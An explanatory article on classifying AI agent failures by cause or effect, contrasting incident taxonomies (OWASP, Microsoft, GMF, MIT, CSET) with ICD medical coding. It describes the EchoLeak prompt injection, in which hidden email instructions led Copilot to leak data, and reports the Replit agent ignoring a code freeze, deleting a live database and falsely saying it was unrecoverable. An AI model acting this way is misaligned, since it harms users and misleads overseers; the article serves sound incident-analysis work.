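# Classifying AI agent failures by cause or by effect, with lessons from medical coding

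## What does it mean to classify an agent failure by cause or by effect?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It may edit files, query a database, send email or spend money. When an agent does harm, or nearly does, the company that built it, the customer, the maintainers of a public incident database and sometimes a regulator may want a record of it. Each of them sorts its records into categories. Some categories describe how an attacker got in, and others describe the fault inside the system or the damage done. Classifying by cause means grouping failures that came about in the same way, and classifying by effect means grouping failures that did the same kind of harm. Many current schemes mix the two in a single list, so one failure fits several categories.

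Medicine has dealt with the same difficulty for much longer than AI research has. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has separate codes for an underlying disease and for its manifestations, and researchers have repeatedly measured how often medical coders choose the same code for the same case. Two incidents from 2025 show where the difficulty lies in classifying AI agent failures.

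### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot give away a company's internal data by sending an employee an email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the email carried hidden instructions, which Copilot read with the rest of the mail and followed. The employee did not have to click anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and told Microsoft. Microsoft's first fix, in April, was incomplete, and Aim withheld its findings until 11 June, when the fix was complete. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected. The flaw's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also lists its exploitation status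 as "none".

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with it when the agent deleted the live database. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's architecture had no way to enforce a freeze. No attacker was involved. The agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and these deleted live data because development work used the same database. The agent then wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it manually, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called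 the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company then separated development databases from live ones.

### Vector, mechanism, event and consequence

Stories like these mix several kinds of fact, and classification begins by separating them. The attack vector is the route by which an outside party causes a failure. The mechanism is the fault or process inside the agent system that turns a trigger into a wrong action. The event is the wrong action as an onlooker could observe it, and the consequence is the harm or loss that results.

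| | EchoLeak | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | An email from outside the organisation | None |
| Mechanism | Copilot handled outside text and the user's own instructions together, without a firm boundary between them | After empty query results the agent ran destructive commands, with direct access to live data and no enforceable freeze |
| Event | Disclosure of internal data, which researchers demonstrated | Unauthorised deletion of a live database |
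| Consequence | No known harm to customers | Temporary loss of some 2,400 records, and disruption to the business |

The Replit deletion has no vector to record, and a better investigation would not find one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems, and found no adversary behind 92 of them, about a fifth. Of those 92, 87 harmed a real party. The fraction is not an estimate for all agent failures, because the registry includes only what somebody chose to publish, and its authors' employer sells agent-security products. The registry has a separate field for the vector, and one of the field's eight possible values, "no-adversary autonomous action", does not name a route. A scheme that sorted by vector alone would put all 92 events in one undivided category, which would hold nearly half of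 the catalogue's 184 cases of realised harm.

For EchoLeak, by contrast, the attack vector is clear but the consequence field is empty, so Kumar and colleagues code it as a demonstrated capability. This is typical of flaws responsibly disclosed by researchers or vendors, as only two of those 199 records involved realised harm. Classifying such a case by effect means using the harm it could have caused. The vulnerability record does this in its title, which lists EchoLeak as an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability". A separate field gives the underlying weakness as a form of injection, meaning that the system treats outside content as a command.

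Judging a harm that has not happened leaves room for dispute, and the same record has an example. On a severity scale that runs to 10, Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. The two scorers gave identical answers to every question about how an attack would proceed. They parted over its effects, namely whether the damage could reach beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. (The scoring system also has an item called "attack vector", with the value "network" in this case. That item concerns how remote an attacker can be, and it is much coarser than the route itself.)

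The mechanism is the hardest of the four to establish. For EchoLeak, Aim's researchers spent about three months analyzing Copilot, and their chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, pointed to a design flaw in which agents process trusted and untrusted data together. For Replit, we know the surrounding conditions, chiefly the shared database, but not what happened in the model between the empty results and the destructive command. In later replies, the agent gave panic as the reason. But a model generates such an explanation on request and after the fact, as it would any other text, and this agent had just given a false account of the recovery options.

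Both cases also raise the question of what counts as an "agent" and an "incident". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals set by a user, and it treats agency as a matter of degree. By that definition, Copilot has relatively little agency. Kumar and colleagues label it an "assistant" in the EchoLeak case because it fetched the email during a session the user had started. They label Replit's agent "semi-autonomous" because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one.

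An incident, in the broad sense, is one recorded occasion on which an AI system did harm or nearly did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act both require harm to have occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public repository, also accepts near harm. Nobody has shown an attacker using EchoLeak, so it isn't an incident under the first two definitions and counts under the third only on a slightly generous reading.

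### Axes, and lists that mix them

Each row of the table is an axis, which is a way to classify incidents by the answer to one question. An incident can have a value on every axis, just as a person has both a height and an age. A mixed list combines categories from different axes, so a coder who must pick one category is choosing which question to answer.

Two public records of the Replit deletion illustrate the difference. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), from its incident monitor, lists the harm types as economic or property harm and reputational harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has a machine-made classification under "lack of capability or robustness", with the intent marked as unintentional. Both classifications are defensible and they don't conflict, because the first describes what the deletion did and the second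 describes why it happened. A single list that offered "property harm" and "lack of robustness" as alternatives would cause problems, and lists of roughly that sort are in wide use. One example is *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, a list of ten categories from a well-known software-security project. It gives EchoLeak as an example of "Agent Goal Hijack" and Replit as an example of "Rogue Agents".

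Classifying by cause and classifying by effect can both be right. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies of why an incident occurred from taxonomies of the harm it caused, and argue that a repository can usefully apply several at once because they help answer different questions. Wang and colleagues caution that errors, harms, risks and functional failures are not interchangeable, so the designers of a scheme have to decide which of them it classifies.

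Records can be wrong even about an incident's consequence, which seems like the most observable axis. The AI-generated explanatory text in the OECD entry describes the Replit data loss as permanent, but Lemkin got the data back. Early reports tend to settle on a consequence before anyone knows how the incident ends.

### Cause and effect as positions in a chain

The two axes are hard to keep apart because the same event can be both a cause and an effect. Computer scientists have long described failure as a chain, in terms that go back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) explains that a fault may lie dormant in a system until something activates it and it produces an error, which is an incorrect internal state. If the error makes the system depart from the service it should deliver,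 that departure is a failure. The failure of one component can in turn be the fault that causes a failure in another component that depends on it.

Replit's shared database fits this description well, because it was a dormant fault as long as nobody ran a destructive command. However, sources use "fault" and "error" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard that reverses their order, so that the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software. The term "mechanism" avoids this disagreement because it covers everything between the trigger and the wrong action.

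A leaked credential can be an effect or a cause, depending on which failure is being recorded. If an agent discloses an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, the leak is an effect in the record of that disclosure. If a stranger then uses the token to get into another system, the leak is a cause in the record of the break-in, and more exactly the vector. Kumar and colleagues list a case from 2026 in which somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. In another of their records, 11,908 credentials proved to be valid and the affected vendors replaced or revoked keys. The leak there was an effect, and the record describes no further failure that it caused. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention leaked credentials only as a cause, one that lets agents operate beyond their intended scope.

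The category "credential leak" is therefore not inherently a cause or an effect. Its place depends on which wrong action the coder chooses as the event. Whatever led to that action is the vector or mechanism, and whatever resulted from it is the consequence. Two coders who choose different events will produce records that look contradictory, but both may be accurate.

It is not always obvious which event to classify. In the Replit case, most people would choose the deletion, but the agent's false statement about recovery was also a wrong action, and according to the AI Incident Database it delayed the recovery. One could record the statement as part of the first incident or as a second event with its own mechanism (according to SaaStr's account, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups). Sidhu and colleagues list when a single incident begins and ends among the field's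 open problems.

### What incident categories are for

Public repositories already hold more incidents than most people could read. In a snapshot taken on 17 June 2026, Wang and colleagues found 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. Categories make it possible to count the records, though how useful the counts are depends on the question the categories were designed to answer. An insurer can use a rise in data loss to estimate future claims, but an engineer cannot use it to work out what to fix.

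Comparison is more demanding, because the categories must mean the same thing in different places. Among 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AI Incident Database incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues found only six that appeared in both repositories. Anyone who wants a fuller picture has to combine the sources, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that the design of a taxonomy determines how far records can be combined across systems, jurisdictions and periods.

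The mechanism matters most for assigning repairs. Replit separated its databases because the agent could reach live data from a development session. Nobody could have identified that repair from the label "property harm". A stolen password could have caused the same harm, but would have required different work by a different team.

Priorities usually depend on a failure's consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, while the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic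 risk. Because the fourth is defined by the model's behaviour, a company can be required to report it before anyone has been harmed. There is a case for mixing the two kinds of definition if a legislature wants early warning.

### Measuring whether coders agree

Every one of these uses assumes that two people would file the same incident in the same way. Inter-coder agreement measures how often they do. The simplest version is the percentage of cases on which two independent coders choose the same category, but coders who guessed would agree on some cases too. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

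κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the coders reached, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can change the result considerably, as two cases with the same raw agreement show.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents, answer one yes-or-no question about each, and agree on 80. In the first case, the question is whether an outside party caused the failure, and each coder answers yes half the time. They would both say yes by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of incidents and both say no in another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

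Now suppose the question is about something rare, such as whether the agent concealed what it had done, and each coder says yes to only 10 of 100 incidents. The coders still agree on 80 incidents, but chance agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance. Since each coder says yes 10 times and they disagree on 20 incidents, each must have said no to every incident the other marked yes. The coders therefore never agree on a case of concealment, only on the 80 incidents where both said no.

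Statisticians disagree about whether κ is too low here. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's κ has been criticized and that an alternative, Gwet's coefficient, has become more popular. Gwet's coefficient estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.76 in the 90/10 case. For failure records, the lower value seems more useful because the rare category is often the one people most want to find. κ is best read alongside the raw agreement and the share of cases in each category.

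Conventions differ on what counts as a good κ. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumour images, follows a common convention in calling 0.6 or more "substantial". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on laboratory testing, reports a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate" and "strong" begins at 0.80. According to the commentary, McHugh argues that 61% agreement would leave an error rate of about 40%. This argument confuses κ with raw agreement (in the balanced case above, a κ of 0.60 corresponded to 80% agreement), but requiring a higher κ where mistakes have serious consequences can still be justified without it.

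Krippendorff's alpha (α) serves the same purpose. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of coders, and when coders have skipped some cases. With two coders and complete data it is very close to κ, and in both worked cases the two differ by less than 0.01. Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised it, advised researchers to rely on data with an α of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and to set aside anything lower. By that standard, 80% raw agreement is too low even in the balanced case. Two coders with evenly used categories need about 83% agreement to reach an α of 0.67 and 90% to reach 0.80. With a 90/10 split, they need more than 96% to reach 0.80.

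κ also assumes that the categories are mutually exclusive, and a mixed list breaks that assumption. Imagine a list with two categories, "injection" and "data leak", and a set of incidents like EchoLeak in which every case is both. Two coders understand each incident perfectly and agree on every fact, but the form allows one category, so each picks between the two at random. They will match half the time, chance agreement is also one half, and κ is 0. Better training would not raise it, since neither coder has made a mistake. If the form asked for the mechanism and the consequence separately, the same two people would agree on every case.

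## How do current taxonomies sort agent failures?

OWASP, the software-security project, publishes a list of ten risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and most current agents. The 2025 edition, as described in the slide presentation *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), has separate entries for "Prompt Injection" and "Sensitive Information Disclosure", much like the imagined list that offers "injection" and "data leak" as alternatives. EchoLeak belongs under both entries because it was an injection that disclosed sensitive information.

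OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts contributed to the list, which aimed to give builders and defenders a starting point for reducing risk. OWASP now also uses it to classify incidents. Its roundup of exploits from July to September 2026 matches each entry to both the agentic list and the LLM list, according to the overview.

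### OWASP's ten categories

The table gives the axis that best fits each category's definition and a second axis that the definition also involves. The definitions come from Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides, which still label them a "Release Candidate". The definitions do not mention axes, so the last two columns are an interpretation.

| Category | What it covers | Main axis | Also touches |
|---|---|---|---|
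| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker has changed what the agent is trying to do | Mechanism | Vector |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Event | Mechanism |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent has, or passes on, more authority than it should | Mechanism | Event |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The trouble came in through an outside component | Vector | Mechanism |
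| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs unsafe code | Event | Mechanism |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The information the agent relies on is corrupt | Mechanism | Vector |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without adequate checks | Mechanism | Vector |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None of the four (pattern of spread) | Consequence |
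| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | Mechanism | Event |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Event (a behaviour) | Mechanism |

Some of these placements are debatable. The fault in trust exploitation, for instance, lies in a person, so it is a mechanism only if the "agent system" includes the people who approve its actions. Small changes of wording can also change where a category belongs. One of Sotiropoulos's slides calls the first category "Agent Behavior Hijack", which would make it an event that an onlooker could see. An onlooker would have to infer a changed goal, because it is internal to the agent.

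No category is defined mainly by consequence, although the slides mention harm throughout. In Sotiropoulos's examples, data leaves the organisation under goal hijack, tool misuse and supply chain. Deletion is a possible result under tool misuse, privilege abuse, supply chain and rogue agents. To count the agents that deleted data in a given year, someone would have to read the incidents in at least four categories one by one.

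OWASP, as quoted by the security vendor Adversa AI, explicitly limits the cascading failures category to "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". Since every fault that spreads also has an origin, an incident in this category will usually need a second category to cover it. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent raises a false alarm, and other defensive agents then shut down parts of the network. The false alarm may be the agent's own mistake, or an attacker may have planted it. Both cases count as cascading failures, although the repairs have little in common. The slide's explanation of how cascades arise is almost word for word the explanation for memory poisoning. This is probably a copying error, which is easy to make when a category has no cause of its own.

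According to the vendor Indusface, goal hijack requires an attacker who redirects the agent, either live or through content planted in advance. Memory poisoning corrupts stored information that affects future sessions, and rogue agents go wrong without any attacker. *OWASP ASI01*, from the vendor Galileo, draws the same boundaries. Whether there was an attacker and how long the corruption lasted are separate questions, so one failure can fit two categories. For example, if an attacker plants content that the agent stores and that changes its goal a week later, both goal hijack and memory poisoning apply.

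Sources also disagree more than the vendors suggest about whether compromised agents count as rogue. Sotiropoulos lists gradual drift, compromised components and repeated injections, which generally come from an attacker, among the causes of rogue behaviour. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* likewise summarises the category as covering "compromised or misaligned agents". A coder relying on TechRepublic would therefore put a compromised agent in the category, while one relying on Indusface would leave it out.

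### Second homes for EchoLeak and Replit

When they announced the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues named an example for six of the ten categories. Besides EchoLeak and Replit, they placed an incident with Amazon's coding assistant Amazon Q under tool misuse and an exploit involving the code-hosting service GitHub under supply chain. They put a case with AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, under code execution, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini under memory poisoning. They named no incident for privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or trust exploitation. Such gaps can be expected in a list that also covers anticipated risks. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past incidents as an open problem in the field.

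Coders who agree on the facts of EchoLeak could reasonably classify it as goal hijack, privilege abuse or tool misuse. Goal hijack is reasonable because, in the variant that Sotiropoulos describes, the employee asks for a summary of an email thread and the agent ends up sending earlier messages and attachments out of the company. Sotiropoulos also points out that Copilot leaked the data with the victim's permissions, and an agent that uses one person's authority to benefit another comes close to the definition of privilege abuse. The case also resembles tool misuse, which covers agents that stay within their permissions but use legitimate functions to harmful effect.

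Accounts of the Replit incident differ on the facts. Sotiropoulos says the agent made up a maintenance task, deleted the database and gave misleading answers about it, which sounds like a rogue agent. SaaStr's account describes empty query results, a shared database and a freeze that couldn't be enforced. These details make the deletion look more like privilege abuse, since the agent had authority over live data that the work didn't require. The deletion could also count as code execution. Sotiropoulos introduces that category as agents that generate or run unsafe code as part of a task, which would cover the deletion, but the formal definition requires crafted prompts or poisoned inputs, which would exclude it.

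The choice of label affects what people do next. "Rogue agent" directs attention to the model and ways of monitoring its behaviour, while "privilege abuse" directs it to what the agent could reach. Replit addressed the latter by separating its databases.

Another reason an incident like Replit's ends up under rogue agents is that most of OWASP's ten definitions presuppose an attacker or hostile input. Only privilege abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents clearly allow for a failure without either. The registry by Kumar and colleagues has 92 events with no adversary, and most of them would have to go into those three categories, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent.

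The list can still serve its original purpose. A security team can go through the ten headings and check whether its agent is exposed to each. If two headings lead to the same weakness, the team looks at it twice, which takes little extra time. Sotiropoulos says the list aims to provide focus, examples and mitigations, and a mixed list can provide all three. The mix becomes a problem when somebody has to put an incident in one category and count the results.

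### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy in April 2025, eight months before OWASP. Microsoft built it from failures found in its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside practitioners. It divides failure modes into two groups. Security failures result in a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity of the agent system. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society.

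Both definitions refer to effects, so the top level of the taxonomy classifies failures by effect. A coder classifying the Replit deletion would still hesitate between security and safety. Data became unavailable, which suggests security, but the data belonged to a customer and was not part of the agent system, and harm to a user suggests safety.

Microsoft also marks each failure mode as "novel" if it occurs only in agentic systems, or "existing" if other AI systems have shown it before. These labels describe the history of the technology and don't show how a particular incident happened or what effect it had. The taxonomy identifies the effects of failures separately from the failure modes, which is more useful for incident records. OWASP's list does not separate the two.

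The individual failure modes are still of different kinds. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) mentions several from the first version. Cross-domain prompt injection, in which instructions arrive in outside content, is a way into the system. Memory poisoning and agent compromise are conditions of the system. Bypass of human approval is closer to an event, since an action goes ahead without the review it should have had.

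The revision came out in June 2026 and added seven categories. Microsoft gives four reasons for it. Three are changes in technology: open-source agent frameworks spread rapidly, use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) grew, and computer-use agents entered production. MCP is a standard way to connect models to external tools, and software related to it had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Computer-use agents work through a graphical interface, as a person does. The fourth reason is a year of tests on deployed agents, which confirmed some of the original predictions and disproved others.

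| Category added in 2026 | Main axis | Also touches |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Vector | Mechanism |
| Goal hijacking | Mechanism | The attacker's aim |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | Mechanism | Event |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Vector | The type of agent |
| Session context contamination | Mechanism | Vector |
| MCP / plugin abuse | Vector | The technology involved |
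| Capability / architecture disclosure | Event | Vector of a later attack |

Goal hijacking is the most interesting addition because Microsoft's reason for it concerns which axis to classify failures on. Microsoft thought the first version's category for agent compromise did not distinguish well enough between how an agent is compromised and the attacker's "strategic objective" of giving it a different goal. Goal hijacking covers cases in which hostile instructions look like part of the legitimate task and silently change the agent's final goal, without fully compromising the agent.

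Microsoft rightly distinguishes how an attacker gained influence from what the attacker wanted, but the revision puts the two categories in the same list, where a coder may have to choose between them. A separate field for the attacker's aim would have been cleaner, because the aim isn't a vector, mechanism, event or consequence. The boundary between the categories also depends on whether the compromise was "full", which someone with only a public report could seldom judge.

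Two of the other additions also overlap. Microsoft counts MCP servers and plugin registries among the entry points for supply chain compromise, and MCP / plugin abuse includes hostile instructions from such servers, so a malicious server could belong to either category. Separating the axes would not solve this problem, because both categories are mainly about vectors. They would need a rule for which one takes precedence.

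Like the leaked credential, capability disclosure can be both a failure and a cause of later failures. An agent acts wrongly when it reveals how its tools or approval rules work. Microsoft found that many of its highest-impact attacks depended on details obtained this way, so the disclosure also belongs in the record of the later attack as a cause.

In the testers' results, one attack often spanned several categories. Bypass of human approval was the failure mode they exploited most consistently. They also frequently saw cross-domain prompt injection and memory poisoning, often together. Microsoft reports these frequencies in words rather than counts, so they support only a rough ranking. Still, if two failure modes commonly occur in the same attack, a form that allows only one will lose information about many attacks. Microsoft recommends using the categories as a checklist rather than in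 such a form. For each category, developers ask whether it can occur in their system and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

### Schemes for labelling past incidents

Other schemes were built from past incidents or have since been used to label them. The AI Incident Database hosts several, including GMF, short for goals, methods and failures. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents GMF as three linked sets of labels. The goal is what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition. The method is how its makers built it, for instance with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The failure cause is a technical reason for the misbehaviour, such as "concept drift", where the patterns a model learned no longer hold. Only the failure cause describes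 a mechanism, since the goal and method are the same whether or not the system fails.

GMF includes the system's goal and method because they help a coder infer the cause of a failure. The goal is nearly always clear from press reports, so the coder starts by looking up earlier incidents with the same goal and infers the likely methods from the ones those systems used. The coder then uses past failures of similar systems and expert knowledge to identify likely causes. The coder marks each label as "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is only more likely than usual, links it to a passage in the reports and explains the reasoning.

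Pittaras and McGregor applied GMF to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The coders marked 51% of the labels as "potential". Goals are nearly always known, so most of the "potential" labels were presumably methods and causes. The average incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes, so GMF evidently does not force coders to choose between causes. The figures come from the same incidents that the designers used to develop the labels, and the coders were trained to PhD level. A larger group of coders might produce a different mix.

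GMF has no fixed vocabulary, so coders can add labels as technology changes. This partly addresses a concern raised by Sidhu and colleagues, who note that a scheme based on pre-transformer methods would now put most incidents under "other". But it also makes counts harder to compare over time. A coder in 2022 could not have used a label invented in 2026, so a rise in that label's count may only reflect that the label is new.

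A second, more basic limitation is that GMF is designed to identify technical failures, and not all harm involves one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that some AI systems do harm while working exactly as intended, such as those that generate deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of a person).

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the two taxonomies in its AI Risk Repository for risks rather than incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe the causal taxonomy as having three parts, which record whether a human or an AI system was responsible (entity), whether the outcome was intended (intentionality), and whether it arose before or after deployment (timing). The Replit incident is easy to code (an AI system, unintended, after deployment), but an agent that sent an email to the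 wrong person or booked the wrong flight would get the same codes. EchoLeak is harder to code because an attacker would act deliberately and after deployment, while the design flaw that made the attack possible was unintended and probably predated deployment. The codes therefore depend on whether the coder regards the attack or the flaw as the cause.

Sidhu and colleagues class MIT's domain taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, as harm-oriented. Much of it is, but the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which the AI Incident Database assigns to the Replit deletion, names a cause rather than a harm. A system that performs poorly might injure someone, lose money or do no damage. The taxonomy is therefore partly a mix of causes and harms.

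The harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses more on consequences. It separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. Its categories include physical health or safety, financial loss and human-rights violations. EchoLeak fits this scheme as a harm that might have happened. In the Replit case, the lost records would be tangible harm and the damage to the company's reputation would be intangible.

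Effects can also be hard to code. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's coders but did not remove it, partly because coders bring their own cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm was especially hard to code because it is often unclear whether it occurred or only could have. Pittaras and McGregor note that, besides harm, the CSET scheme records facts about the system and its setting, and a limited set of causes such as a failure of robustness.

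MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of its AI Incident Tracker, extends the CSET scheme. It has 13 types of harm, ten of them based on CSET's. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An LLM-based system rates every incident in the AI Incident Database on each type, using five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", so each incident gets 13 ratings rather than a single category. MIT notes that counts overlap because an incident can cause several types of harm. One weakness is that the lowest level combines slight harm with no reported harm, so a reader who sees "negligible" cannot tell which applies.

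### One taxonomy or several?

The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET scheme, GMF and the MIT taxonomies, but none is its official scheme. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, out of more than 750. MIT's tracker, a separate project, covers every incident but relies on automatic labels.

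Sidhu and colleagues draw a contrast between definitions and taxonomies that supports keeping several taxonomies. A legal definition of "incident" determines who must report what, so conflicting definitions cause friction and somebody eventually has to reconcile them. Two taxonomies impose no conflicting duties, so an engineer can use GMF to find past failures of similar systems while a policy analyst uses CSET's categories to follow trends in harm.

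The database's editors also need more than one axis. They call an incident that repeats a known one a "variant", which Paeth and colleagues define as having the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems. An editor could not identify a variant from its harm alone or its cause alone.

However, each additional scheme needs people to apply it. Coders using GMF must record supporting passages and written reasons, and by 2024 GMF covered only about a quarter of the database. Studying which technical failures lead to which harms would have required incidents with both GMF and CSET labels, and at most 188 incidents could have had both. Automatic labelling removes much of this work, if the labels are good enough.

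The number of schemes is itself a problem. Paeth and colleagues cite a review that drew on 172 papers and other resources to produce a single high-level taxonomy of harms. Sidhu and colleagues warn that without standard classifications, it may be hard to compare how providers, sectors and jurisdictions sort and prioritise incidents.

Sidhu and colleagues say that reasonable people classify the same incident differently because the available categories overlap and serve different analytical purposes. The difference in purpose is a strong argument for keeping several classifications, since a reader learns more when one person records the cause and another records the harm. Overlap is a weak argument, because when two people record the same thing under categories with different boundaries, the reader learns little and can't add up the results.

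The OWASP and Microsoft security lists both have categories for supply chain, memory poisoning and goal hijacking, but the boundaries differ. If an attacker changed an agent's goal and also took complete control of the agent, OWASP's definition of goal hijacking would cover the incident. Microsoft's list would put it under agent compromise, because its definition of goal hijacking excludes full compromise. Anyone who combined records classified under the two lists by matching category names would get a wrong total for goal hijacking.

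Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without being too coarse to be informative. The existing schemes show how hard this is. MIT's causal taxonomy comes fairly close to being mutually exclusive, but it assigns the same three labels to nearly every agent failure that has no attacker. OWASP's categories are much more specific, but they overlap, and EchoLeak fits three of them.

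## How does medical coding separate a cause from its manifestations?

The ICD is also a mixed list. Some chapters group diseases by cause, others by organ, and one is for symptoms. Tuberculosis of the knee is both an infection and a joint disease, so it could go in either of two chapters, much as EchoLeak could go under injection or disclosure. The World Health Organization (WHO) leaves these overlaps in place and has written rules for which chapter takes precedence, when a coder must give two codes, and which code comes first.

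### Chapters on several axes

WHO's *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems* (2016), the instruction manual for ICD-10, describes the ICD as a "variable-axis classification", meaning that the basis for grouping diseases changes from one part to another. The pattern comes from William Farr, a nineteenth-century English statistician who proposed five groups, only one of them based on anatomy: epidemic diseases, constitutional or general diseases, local diseases arranged by site, developmental diseases, and injuries. In 1856 he wrote that a physician, a pathologist and a jurist could each classify diseases in whatever way best served their own inquiries.

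WHO's collaborating centres considered several other structures while preparing ICD-10. The *Tabular List* (2023), an edition of ICD-10 from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that none had enough advantages to justify replacing the existing one. Many satisfied users also wanted to keep it "whatever its apparent inconsistencies". Their satisfaction is fairly weak evidence of quality, since anyone with decades of records in one scheme has a reason to keep it.

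Some chapters cover what WHO calls the "special groups", which include infections, cancers, pregnancy and injuries. Under the main rule of precedence, coders put a condition in one of these chapters if it could go either there or in the chapter for a body system. Notes at the start of each chapter list the conditions that belong elsewhere. Pregnancy and the period around birth also take precedence over the other special groups, so a bladder infection in a pregnant woman goes in the pregnancy chapter.

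ICD-11 keeps this arrangement, and WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) gives more of the reasoning. Conditions are classified mainly by cause, so viral hepatitis goes with infections, although it is a disease of the liver. Stomach ulcers stay in the digestive chapter because they have several causes, only some of them bacterial. A syndrome of unknown cause goes with the most relevant organ. Where cause and organ matter equally, the condition stays where earlier editions put it. WHO also rejected a suggestion to move skin wounds to the skin chapter, reasoning that prevention will focus on what caused the wound.

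Some placements are conventions. Cancer of the oesophagus could go with cancers or with digestive diseases, and WHO says that such decisions depend on international agreement and legacy. Each condition has one official place, where statisticians count it, but the ICD-11 software can also display it in a second place. A digestive specialist can then find oesophageal cancer in the digestive chapter without anyone counting it twice. Microsoft's categories for supply chain compromise and MCP abuse overlap, but a case that fits both has no official place.

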